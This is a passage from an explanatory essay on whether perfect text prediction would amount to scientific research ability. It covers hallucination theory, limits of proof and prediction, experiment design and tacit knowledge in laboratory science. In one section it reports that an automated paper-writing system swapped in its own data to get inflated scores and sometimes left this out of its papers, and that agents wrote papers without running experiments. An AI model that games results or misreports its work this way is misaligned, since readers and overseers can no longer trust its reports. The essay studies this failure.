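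A commenter on Barnett's post questioned whether the fitted floor was related to the entropy of language, since the loss of a different kind of network might level off at a different value. Barnett replied that the two should be equal for a broad enough class of models, but conceded that real models might not reach that floor, partly because they can only read a limited amount of preceding text. The same commenter saw no reason why the loss on random web pages should equal the loss on scientific papers. Barnett agreed and said he had no scaling data for papers. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) later found that losses on very different datasets, including some consisting only of code, are related by shifted power laws, in which the gap above the floor on one dataset is proportional to a power of the gap on another. A researcher could therefore convert web loss into paper loss, but would still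 need to know both floors.

### Reporting an experiment that nobody ran

A paper describes work done elsewhere, whereas the moves of a chess game are the whole performance. Readers infer that the work was done because scientists who describe an experiment on 40 mice have usually run it, and because inventing one can end a career. A language model can write the same description when no experiment took place.

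Suppose nobody has run a particular trial of the blood-pressure drug, the best estimate from existing knowledge is a 60% chance that the drug works, and journals would publish either outcome. A perfect predictor would give a 60% probability to a paper reporting success and 40% to one reporting failure. One sample might confidently report that the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points in 40 mice, with methods, error bars and a paragraph on limitations. About 40% of samples would report failure just as confidently. The prose, the statistics and the rate of success all match what researchers would publish, so the ideal judge cannot tell the samples from researchers' papers.

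Over many drugs like this one, a single sampled paper reaches the right conclusion 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always predicting success would be right 60% of the time. Even a sampled paper that reaches the right conclusion makes false claims about the mice.

The model does have the 60% forecast. A user could recover it by generating many papers and counting the successes, but a single paper doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is.

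A judge with a laboratory could expose the invented papers by running the trials. Barnett and Besiroglu allow their judge tools and unlimited time when they describe the idea informally, but the judge in their derivation knows only how likely each text is. Barnett suggests in his post that papers "genuinely judged to be high quality and not fraudulent" presumably come from a process that performs all the essential steps of research. The argument depends mostly on this condition, because nobody can tell whether a paper meets it just by reading the paper. When a commenter objected that most science requires looking at the world, Barnett agreed. He said he was mainly trying to predict when models would reason reliably over long stretches of text, and that this might not have a large scientific impact immediately.

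Theoretical work on hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, shows that good prediction leads to invention. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* considers facts that follow no pattern, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur, has to reserve some probability for facts it has never seen. It can't tell which unseen possibilities are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates how much probability the model must reserve. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that if 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

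Kalai and colleagues also note that a model exactly matching the distribution of error-free text would make no errors. This uses a stronger meaning of "perfect" than the drug example does, so the two are consistent. Their ideal model gives probability only to true birthdays, which it could learn only from a prohibitively large amount of data. But no existing text contains the outcome of a trial that nobody has run. A predictor limited to existing knowledge can therefore be perfect only in the weaker sense, and sampling from it will produce made-up outcomes.

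Developers can reduce fabrication by making a model's predictions worse. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments in which concentrating a model's probability on facts it had learned well made it less calibrated and reduced its false statements.

A reader can learn little from a finished paper about how the work was done. Current systems that write papers show this, although they are far from perfect predictors and many of them run real experiments in code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two such systems on an artificial task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes. Because 20% or 30% of the test labels had been flipped, a valid method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. In four of its twenty runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied data with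 a smaller sample or with data of its own, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for methodological flaws. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, cite later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from the same project. They also describe a test called BadScientist, in which AI agents wrote papers without running any experiments, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) explains that even a careful reviewer with only the manuscript could not tell if a system had made up all its ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes.

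### Why proofs are different

A judge can check each step of a proof from the text alone, even if the judge could not have found the proof. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a logical formula with many variables. Finding values that make the formula true can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed set of values is easy.

An invalid proof therefore gives the model away, and the resulting gap from real proofs is reducible loss. Cao and Vempala put a limit on this gap. Let d be the reducible loss per token, in nats, and let k be the number of tokens the judge reads. When the model continues real texts, the rate at which its output passes any yes-or-no check differs from the rate for genuine text by at most

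√(k × d / 2)

For proofs of 1,000 tokens and a reducible loss of 0.001 nats per token, the limit is 0.71, which guarantees very little. If the reducible loss falls to 0.00002 nats per token, the limit is 0.1. In that case, if all the genuine proofs are valid, at least 90% of the model's proofs are valid too, and all of them are if the reducible loss is zero.

Cao and Vempala's main theorem shows that minimising next-token loss, with networks of a suitable size, produces a model that passes every check up to a chosen complexity, even though training doesn't specify the checks. The theorem allows the network's running time to grow exponentially with the length of text that the judge reads, so it does not show that a practical network could do this.

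For proofs, indistinguishability implies competence, at the standard of the proofs in the text. If one published proof in twenty contains an error, a perfect predictor will produce flawed proofs at the same rate. The guarantee also covers only texts that people actually continue with a proof, and a web page stating a famous open conjecture is rarely followed by one.

Someone still has to check a paper to find its errors. In 2025 the journal *Physics Letters B* published a theoretical article based on work by GPT-5. *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a blog post about the episode, says that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim looked at the article and after a while realised that it was nonsense. The journal had missed the error, but Oppenheim found it without unpublished data. If the article had reported invented measurements, careful reading might not have exposed them.

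### Typical papers and important ones

Barnett and Besiroglu infer that a model whose text is indistinguishable from people's performs at least as well as the people who wrote the text. Most of those people wrote ordinary papers. A commenter objected that significant new papers go beyond earlier ones, so the method might only measure the ability to rehash what is already known. Sempere similarly wondered whether texts containing new discoveries fit the mathematical assumption that language is ergodic, meaning that a long enough sample represents the whole.

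Barnett replied that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, rather than to copy its training text exactly. He added that even GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, often wrote new things, such as poems.

A model could write new text without making discoveries, and a judge would be slow to notice that they were missing. Suppose one paper in a thousand is a breakthrough, and a model writes perfect ordinary papers but never a breakthrough. Each ordinary paper raises the judge's log-odds that the model wrote the papers by 0.001 nats, so even an ideal judge would need about 4,600 papers to be 99% sure. A human judge 50 times slower would need about 230,000. The model could pass the Direct Approach's test comfortably without being able to make breakthroughs, which are what people most want from research done by AI.

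A perfect predictor could not have this defect, because it would have to assign breakthroughs the correct probability. In mathematics, about one in a thousand of its sampled papers would contain an important new proof that anyone with the training could check. In medicine, the same fraction would describe important discoveries, but someone would still have to run the experiments to find out which were true.

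## What theory says about computing answers, choosing experiments and acting

Zero reducible loss is a condition on a model's probabilities. It does not limit the computation needed to find them, which for some kinds of text may be beyond any practical machine. It also does not determine how the model responds to data unlike anything in the text, or whether anyone could use its predictions to choose the next experiment.

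### Text that is easy to check but hard to predict

Yudkowsky's prime and hash examples suggested that text can be easy to write and hard to predict. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved a general result of this kind for autoregressive models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. Their example is a language in which every text consists of a logical formula followed by a solution. One formula is

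(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)

and one solution is 1101, meaning that A, B and D are true and C is false. Anyone can check this by substitution. Of the 16 ways to set the four variables, 11 satisfy the formula, and A is true in 8 of those. If all the solutions are equally likely to appear, a perfect predictor gives a probability of 8/11 that the first digit after the formula is 1. With four variables, it could find this number by trying all 16 settings. With 300 variables there are about 10^90 settings.

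An efficient method for computing the probabilities would also solve the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a formula has a solution. Suppose we take any formula, put a new variable E in front, and write "either E is false, or the original formula holds". The new formula always has solutions, because E can be false, but it has solutions with E true exactly when the original formula has a solution. The probability that the first digit is 1, meaning E is true, therefore shows whether the original formula has a solution, depending on whether it is above zero. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves every case of satisfiability.

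Lin and colleagues define an efficient model broadly. Its work per token and its number of parameters may each grow as any fixed power of the text's length, and the parameters could even come from an all-knowing oracle. Under a standard conjecture (NP ⊄ P/poly, roughly that no such system solves satisfiability), no efficient model gives the right probabilities for texts of every length, or even comes within a fixed factor of them. More training data would not help, because the right parameters do not exist. A lookup table would work, but its size would grow exponentially with the text's length.

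The same argument applies with theorems in place of formulas and proofs in place of solutions. Suppose a corpus contains every theorem that has a proof below some length, each followed by a proof that a computer can check. A perfect predictor of this corpus gives zero probability to any token that would make a correct proof impossible. A user could therefore type in one of these theorems, sample one token at a time, and always end up with a proof, so perfect prediction of this corpus implies the ability to find proofs. But finding proofs of limited length is, in general, as hard as satisfiability, so perfect prediction may be unreachable for the same reason. If each proof came before its theorem, the predictor could predict the theorem just by reading the proof's conclusion.

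Published mathematics is probably easier than this corpus, because journals print theorems that somebody managed to prove, while the theorem concerns models that must handle every formula, including the hardest. Lin and colleagues do not know how common such hard languages are. They connect the question to how hard typical cases are, which theorists know little about. The conjecture could also be false. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) includes candidate refutations of a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, among recent AI results. If that hypothesis is false, satisfiability can be solved in less than exponential time, which could still be far too long.

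Checking a model's output can achieve things that efficient prediction alone cannot. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves, assuming only that P ≠ NP, that for some efficient models and efficient yes-or-no checks, sampling from the model and keeping only the texts that pass yields a set of texts that no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly. A mathematician who discards a model's failed proofs may therefore be doing something that better prediction could not replace.

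### How much loss would remain

When a probability is infeasible to compute, getting it wrong may add little to a model's loss. If the original formula has 300 variables and a single solution, the chance that E is true is about one in 10^90, and a model that gets this wrong adds almost nothing to its loss. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) showed that the loss can also be large. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which modern cryptography requires. Under that assumption, every efficient predictor has a reducible loss on some easily generated text that grows in proportion to the text's length.

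Their construction uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. Suppose each text contains 1,024 generated bits followed by the 256-bit seed. The seed determines the whole text, so the irreducible loss is 256 bits. An efficient predictor loses about 1,024 bits before it reaches the seed, so its reducible loss is at least 768 bits. If the seed came first, the predictor would lose 256 bits on it and nothing on the rest.

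A compressor could reach the 256-bit minimum by storing just the seed. An efficient compressor can therefore be perfect on text that no efficient predictor predicts well, so the connection between compression and prediction that Shannon and Mahoney used does not always hold. Mazor and colleagues found that compression and prediction are equivalent, to within two bits per text, only for compressors that keep texts in alphabetical order.

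The order of the text also affects imitators. An imitator of the list of primes can write each product first if it remembers the two primes it picked. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that write one token at a time. Without private memory, such a program sees only the product it has just written and has to factor that number. The paper shows how to replace k bits of private memory with extra computation that grows like 2^k. A program that can insert tokens anywhere avoids the problem by writing the primes and then putting the product in front of them. Mathematicians have the same advantage when they state a theorem whose proof is already in their notes.

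### What written reasoning adds

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Theorists believe this class is much smaller than the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve efficiently.

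A transformer can escape this limit by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back, which researchers call chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), showed that the gain depends on the number of steps. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), proved that even small increases in the number of steps let transformers solve more problems. For an input of length n, for example, some problems can be solved with about n^2.1 steps but not with about n². These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, which training may not find.

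Written reasoning therefore lets a model compute more than it could in one pass through the network. It can write a million tokens of false starts before the first line of a proof, as a mathematician might work for a month before writing one. If the usual conjectures hold, neither the model nor a mathematician can solve the hardest formulas in a feasible number of steps.

The reasoning has to come before the answer. Lin and colleagues show that hidden text after the answer adds no computational power. They also show that a model can generate any solvable formula by first choosing a solution, which stays hidden, and then writing a formula to fit it. This method doesn't help the model solve a formula that someone else has written.

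Hidden reasoning also makes prediction harder to measure. In the corpus of theorems, each proof immediately follows its theorem, so any working the system does has to stay outside the predicted text. The probability the system assigns to a published proof is then a sum over all the private notes that could have led to it, which may be infeasible to compute. A system could therefore write excellent proofs even if nobody could calculate its exact loss on published ones.

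### Contexts that never occur in the text

The loss is an average over text, so a 20-bit error in a context that occurs once in a trillion tokens raises the loss by 0.00000000002 bits, and an error in a context that never occurs doesn't raise it at all.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Position* with a tiny language whose texts are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The texts obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" never occurs in the language because it breaks the ordering rule, but a model can still make the numbers match by adding "bb". A transformer trained on the language did this for 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 training runs. Reizinger and colleagues then gave two more models extra training, one with helpful examples and one with harmful ones. All three models reached the same minimal loss on the language,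 but they differed widely in how often they balanced the letters. This ability came from the network's design and training, not from the loss.

A new experiment may produce a context of this kind, depending on how we define the true probabilities. If they describe only texts that people have written, a table of measurements nobody has made may have a probability of zero, and a perfect predictor could respond to it in any way. If they are the beliefs of an ideal reasoner, almost every conceivable table has a nonzero probability. Reizinger and colleagues point out that there is only one perfect predictor when every text is possible, so perfection would require the right response even to very surprising data.

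This defends the logical claim but doesn't justify using loss as evidence for it. Reizinger and colleagues also prove that a model can be arbitrarily close to perfect prediction and still lack an ability that the perfect predictor has. They show this for learning a task from examples in the prompt, which a scientist would want a model to do with new data.

Perfect prediction of too narrow a range of text can even be a handicap. Suppose that every drug in a corpus lowers blood pressure by exactly 1, 2 or 3 points per milligram, and that a new drug lowers it by 2.4. A perfect predictor of the corpus gives probability only to those three values, so as readings accumulate, it puts more and more probability on 2. The slope of a straight line fitted to the same readings would approach 2.4.

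Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a similar effect in transformers that predicted numbers from noisy examples. Each task had its own hidden set of eight coefficients. Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the best predictor of those tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, they began to do much better than that predictor on new tasks, and they did so by having a training loss slightly above the lowest possible. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks moved them towards the general method.

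Human scientific writing includes many reports of unexpected results and new laws, so an ideal reasoner who had read it would assign some probability to more of them. The argument for research ability requires a predictor that is perfect in this broader sense.

### When a model treats its own choices as evidence

Research also involves acting, and a model's own actions can mislead it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The model was trained on records of an expert who always knew where the prize was. If the model reads that the expert opened box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

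Now the model chooses. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and samples "box 1". If it then treats this choice as one more line of the expert's record, it calculates

P(prize in 1 | expert chose 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

and predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain after sampling "box 2". The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which means that the model was equally likely to choose box 1 wherever the prize was:

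P(prize in 1 | model chose 1) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

A model can make the same mistake with scientific papers. Researchers usually give a high dose only after earlier tests suggest that it is safe, so reading "we gave 50 mg" in a paper is evidence of safety. If the model made up the dose itself, it would be wrong to treat that sentence as evidence of safety.

If a model mistakes its own choices for an expert's, failed experiments may not correct the error. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model picks machine 3 and gets nothing. The failure should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But if the model treats its own pick as the expert's, the pick multiplies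 those odds by six, so they double despite the failure. In one simulated run, a model that made this mistake chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In all three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried several machines and ended up mostly choosing the best one.

Ortega and colleagues proposed a training method that should avoid the error, in which an expert says what the right action would have been in situations that the model's own actions led to. Doing this from recorded demonstrations alone was an open problem, because such records, including research papers, may leave out the expert's reasons. But the error shrinks when the text reveals what the expert knew, and a writer can also state who made a choice and why. A perfect predictor that read "I tossed a coin and opened box 1" would give the prize a probability of 1/2. The error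 comes from misusing the predictions and does not show that they are wrong.

### From predictions to experiments

A predictor that gives the right probabilities for the results of each possible experiment needs only a short additional rule to choose which experiment to run. One such rule picks the experiment with the greatest expected information gain. *AIXIjs* (2017) defines the information gain from an observation as the entropy of one's beliefs before the observation minus their entropy afterwards.

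Suppose that blood pressure has fallen in mice that received a drug. Either the drug worked or the mice got used to being handled, and the two explanations are equally likely. The predictor gives these invented figures:

| Experiment | Chance of a fall if the drug works | Chance of a fall if handling explains it | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug to more mice | 90% | 90% | 0 |
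| Handle mice without the drug | 10% | 90% | 0.53 |

Giving the drug to more mice can't separate the explanations. Handling mice without the drug raises the probability of one explanation to 90%, whatever the result, and reduces the remaining uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47. The rule therefore selects this second experiment, which is a control group. A rule that looked only for the least predictable result would select coin tosses, even though they provide no information about the drug. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that an agent that maximises expected information gain also learns to predict the results of actions it didn't take.

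A researcher can't tell from information gain which questions matter. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, maximises a reward instead. The agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and repeats (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*). To predict a plan's results, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, and a program counts 1,024 times as much as one that is 10 bits longer. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that agents that seek knowledge differ from agents like AIXI only in what they maximise.

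AIXI has no separate instruction to explore, but planning ahead can make experiments worthwhile. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients and an old drug that cures 60% of them. A new drug is equally likely to cure 90% or 20%, so its expected cure rate is 55%. The old drug would be the better choice for a single patient, but with 100 patients the doctor could give the new drug to ten, learn which cure rate it has, and use the better drug for the rest. That plan cures 73 patients on average, compared with 60 for the old drug alone.

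Planning can also leave a mistake uncorrected. If the doctor wrongly believed the new drug was almost certainly useless, the doctor would see no point in running the trial and would never get the data that could correct the belief. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which will ever finish. AIXI shows that an ideal predictor and a planning rule are enough in principle to make an experimenter, but its predictor forecasts whatever the agent will observe, while a language model forecasts text.

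### Predicting what people say and predicting what happens

In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Patel put the case for language models to Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton answered that a model of the world would predict what will happen, while language models predict what a person would say. He added that they have no goal, and that an unexpected event doesn't change them, so they aren't surprised in any useful sense. Patel replied that a model solving a mathematical problem often detects that its approach is failing and starts again. Sutton made an exception for mathematics, where finding a proof is a goal and the work is computation.

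Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs builds models meant to predict the physical world, makes a similar objection. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that much of human knowledge has nothing to do with language. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he points to the lack of household robots and fully self-driving cars as proof.

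Sutton's contrast is weakest for scientific reports, where what people say depends on what happened. A perfect predictor of results sections would have to forecast experiments as well as existing knowledge allows. It would also respond to surprises without changing its parameters, because its probabilities depend on everything in the context, including the last result. The contrast is stronger for events that people rarely describe, such as the movements of a skilled hand. Sutton is also right that a predictor has no goal of its own, so the experimenter also needs a planning rule. LeCun's remark about agents concerns current systems, and a perfect predictor could fail in the way he describes only where human writing contains too little information about the consequences of actions.

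Both objections can also confuse a lack of ability with a lack of access. A chemist locked in a library can't measure anything, but she can still design an experiment. Genewein and colleagues likewise treat an AI system's interfaces with the world as a separate factor from its computing power.

Lampinen and colleagues, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), found that models trained only on recorded data can learn experimental strategies for uncovering causes and use them once they are able to act. Explanations in the data helped. The researchers expect active training to give more robust strategies, and they leave open whether passive learning works as well outside their simplified settings.

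Connecting a predictor and a planning rule to a laboratory is one way to test whether the system lacked only access to experiments or whether, as Sutton claims, text had not taught it what its actions do. It lacked only access if it designs informative experiments from the first day, whereas Sutton is right if it first needs a long period of trial and error to learn the effects of its actions.

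## How much of the research process is written down

The argument that a predictor of papers must model research holds only if the research affects the words in the papers. But a scientist's hunches, failed attempts and manual skills may leave few traces in the published text, so a program trained on that text may not learn much about them. Scientists and sociologists have found that the amount left out differs greatly between a proof and an experiment on mice.

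### The order of thought

In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because the usual form of a paper misrepresents the thinking behind the work. He was not accusing scientists of falsifying their facts. He objected that they write the results section as if they had made their observations without looking for anything, and wait until the discussion to ask whether the observations mean anything.

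Medawar thought the real order was the reverse. A scientist starts by guessing how things will turn out, and uses the guess to decide which experiments are worth running and which observations matter. Medawar wanted authors to put the discussion first and to admit that hypotheses come to them by guesswork and inspiration. The paper on the blood-pressure drug would list a control group of mice that researchers handled but didn't give the drug. It might not mention that somebody was worried handling alone explained the result. A reader who understands experiments can often work out that worry from the control group.

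Medawar admitted that he was exaggerating, and he offered no survey of papers. Later work also found large gaps in methods sections, which Medawar had called OK without further comment.

Some of what is missing may be impossible to write down. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist, introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, which is skill that its holder has not put into words, or cannot. The classic text is his *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would let a beginner ride at the first attempt.

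### Building a laser from the literature

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, looked for tacit knowledge by following a new kind of laser from one laboratory to another. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at high pressure the electric current that drives the laser tends to collapse into an arc. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser, later known as the TEA laser, that worked at atmospheric pressure by using electrical pulses too short for an arc to build up. Anybody who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

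In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Much had been written about the laser by then, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried.

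The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. A British defence laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon learned from North America and became the main source for the others in Britain. A Scottish university got its information from American scientists whom one of its members called family, because they had trained under the same supervisor. In four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped, somebody moved to another laboratory for a time. Two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser failed.

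People who relied on written sources lacked several kinds of information, some of which scientists withheld because they were competing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always proves you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Other details were missing because the authors didn't know they mattered. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the big, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone who had only the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench and connect it with a longer lead. Both arrangements match the diagram, but the longer lead has too much inductance, a property that slows changes in current, so the laser doesn't work.

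Written information could also be misleadingly exact. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. The laboratory that received the equations found the electrodes impossible to make. Meanwhile, another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

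Even an author who withheld nothing could not have written a full account, because nobody fully understood the device. One scientist had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

Collins qualifies this claim. He chose a new experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he notes that someone could in principle reinvent the laser without reading anything. One later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to follow it still began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

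### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes a slower case from the search for gravitational waves. Physicists wanted mirrors made from a material with a high quality factor, or Q, meaning it rings for a long time when struck. A group at Moscow State University had been reporting for about twenty years that sapphire had a Q of up to 400 million. Laboratories in the United States, Scotland and Australia tried to repeat the measurement, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

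The experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches the vibration die away. Any energy that leaks into the thread or its clamp makes the Q look lower than it is. A Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, visited the University of Glasgow to show the team how he worked. He hung the crystal on a very short thread of fine Chinese silk, where they had been using steel piano wire. He sometimes greased the silk by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so their notebook contains entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease". In June 1999, during Checkhov's second visit, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

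Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow group mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. It also had a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the diagram to be schematic. No text could specify exactly how much fat to use, because there are no words for the amount.

The Glasgow team thought the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a low reading after a morning of consistent results, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days. The need for patience would be easy to write down. Collins suggests that authors could state, for example, that their first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven. Scientists leave such sentences out because, under current conventions, they look like an admission of weakness.

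In this paper Collins divides tacit knowledge into five kinds. The table matches them with examples from his two studies.

| Kind of knowledge | Why it is missing from the report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Laser builders who answered questions but volunteered nothing |
| Mismatched salience | The author doesn't realise that the reader needs it | The very short thread |
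| Ostensive | People can show it but can't describe it | The right amount of grease |
| Unrecognised | Nobody has noticed that it matters | The length of the capacitor's lead |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how | Speaking grammatically |

In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins reduced the list to three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but has not been. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. According to Taber's (2013) review of the book, Collins thinks of individuals as parasites that feed on knowledge located in society, and thinks machines cannot do the same.

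Language models have weakened the last claim. In 1974 Collins used the letter x in algebra as an example of unwritten rules. It means the same thing in chalk as in print, but it may stand for different numbers in two equations on the same page. He argued that nobody could list all such rules, and that a list of every past use of x would be no guide to future uses. A language model learns from something very like that list, and current models use x correctly in new problems. They also write grammatical English, an ability Collins believed people could pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. So a model can sometimes learn a community's unwritten rules from its writing, even when no sentence states them. This works best for rules about writing itself, because a rule such as not trusting a morning of low readings affects the published text much less directly.

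### What the methods sections left out

Collins studied a handful of laboratories. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) give figures for a larger sample in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. They selected 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012, and tried to write a complete protocol for each from the paper and its supplementary files.

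None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail to plan a replication without clarification. Seventeen needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers and the density of the cells. Another 137 needed "some" or "moderate" clarification, and 39 needed a lot. In one of the worst cases, the paper did not specify how many cells the researchers had injected into the mice or on which days they took measurements.

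The team therefore had to ask the original authors about every experiment. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 79 (41%). For 61 (32%), they gave no help or didn't reply. Some answers added nothing, such as "a standard procedure was used". Only four experiments had any of their original data public, and for 131 the authors shared no data even when asked. One group had left a useful test out of its paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures.

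A full protocol was not always enough to carry out an experiment. Reviewers approved detailed plans for 87 experiments, often with advice from the original authors. The team started 76 of these and had to modify the procedure in 51. In one experiment, cancer spread through the mice as expected, but the team could not detect the glow meant to reveal it. They had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to find the right timing. The team completed 50 of the 193 experiments.

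These replications might have failed because the original procedure depended on a detail that nobody recognised, like the capacitor's lead, or because the replicators made a mistake. The original result might also have been wrong. In that case, there was no missing detail to find, and a program that inferred one from the paper would be making it up.

### Studies that nobody wrote up

Whole studies can also go unreported. To count them, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used a programme that runs survey experiments for American researchers. The programme accepts proposals only after peer review and keeps a record of every experiment, so Franco and colleagues could find out what had happened to each one. They checked whether the results of 221 experiments had supported the researchers' hypotheses and whether those results had been published.

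| Result | Experiments run | Never written up | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null (most hypotheses failed) | 48 | 31 (65%) | 10 (21%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 40 (49%) |
| Strong (most hypotheses held) | 91 | 4 (4%) | 56 (62%) |

Researchers never wrote up most of the null results that went unpublished. Among the studies they wrote up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to whether a journal published the study. Twenty-six researchers explained by email why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen believed that the result had no chance of publication, although some found it interesting. Two others later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

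Null results made up 22% of the experiments but only 9% of the publications. A perfect predictor of the published papers would therefore predict a null result 9% of the time. That figure would be much too optimistic as a forecast for a new experiment.

### Records that people make while they work

Besides papers, research produces records that sometimes preserve the mistakes and changes of mind that authors later remove. How many of these records are public depends heavily on the field.

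In mathematics, the best-known example is Polymath, a series of projects in which mathematicians work on problems together in public. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns lines in many-dimensional versions of noughts and crosses. They found one within weeks. In the comments, people proposed approaches, objected to them and gave some of them up, and very little of that appears in an ordinary proof. But participants could still try things on paper and post only what seemed promising.

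Records of the research process are rare in mathematics, but this matters less than in biology because readers can still check a published proof. By contrast, the early articles on the TEA laser did not contain enough information for a trained physicist to build one. Medawar said that discovery and proof can depend on the same process in deduction, but are separate acts of mind in experimental science. The Polymath discussion suggests that mathematics is less orderly than he implied, since its participants also began with guesses.

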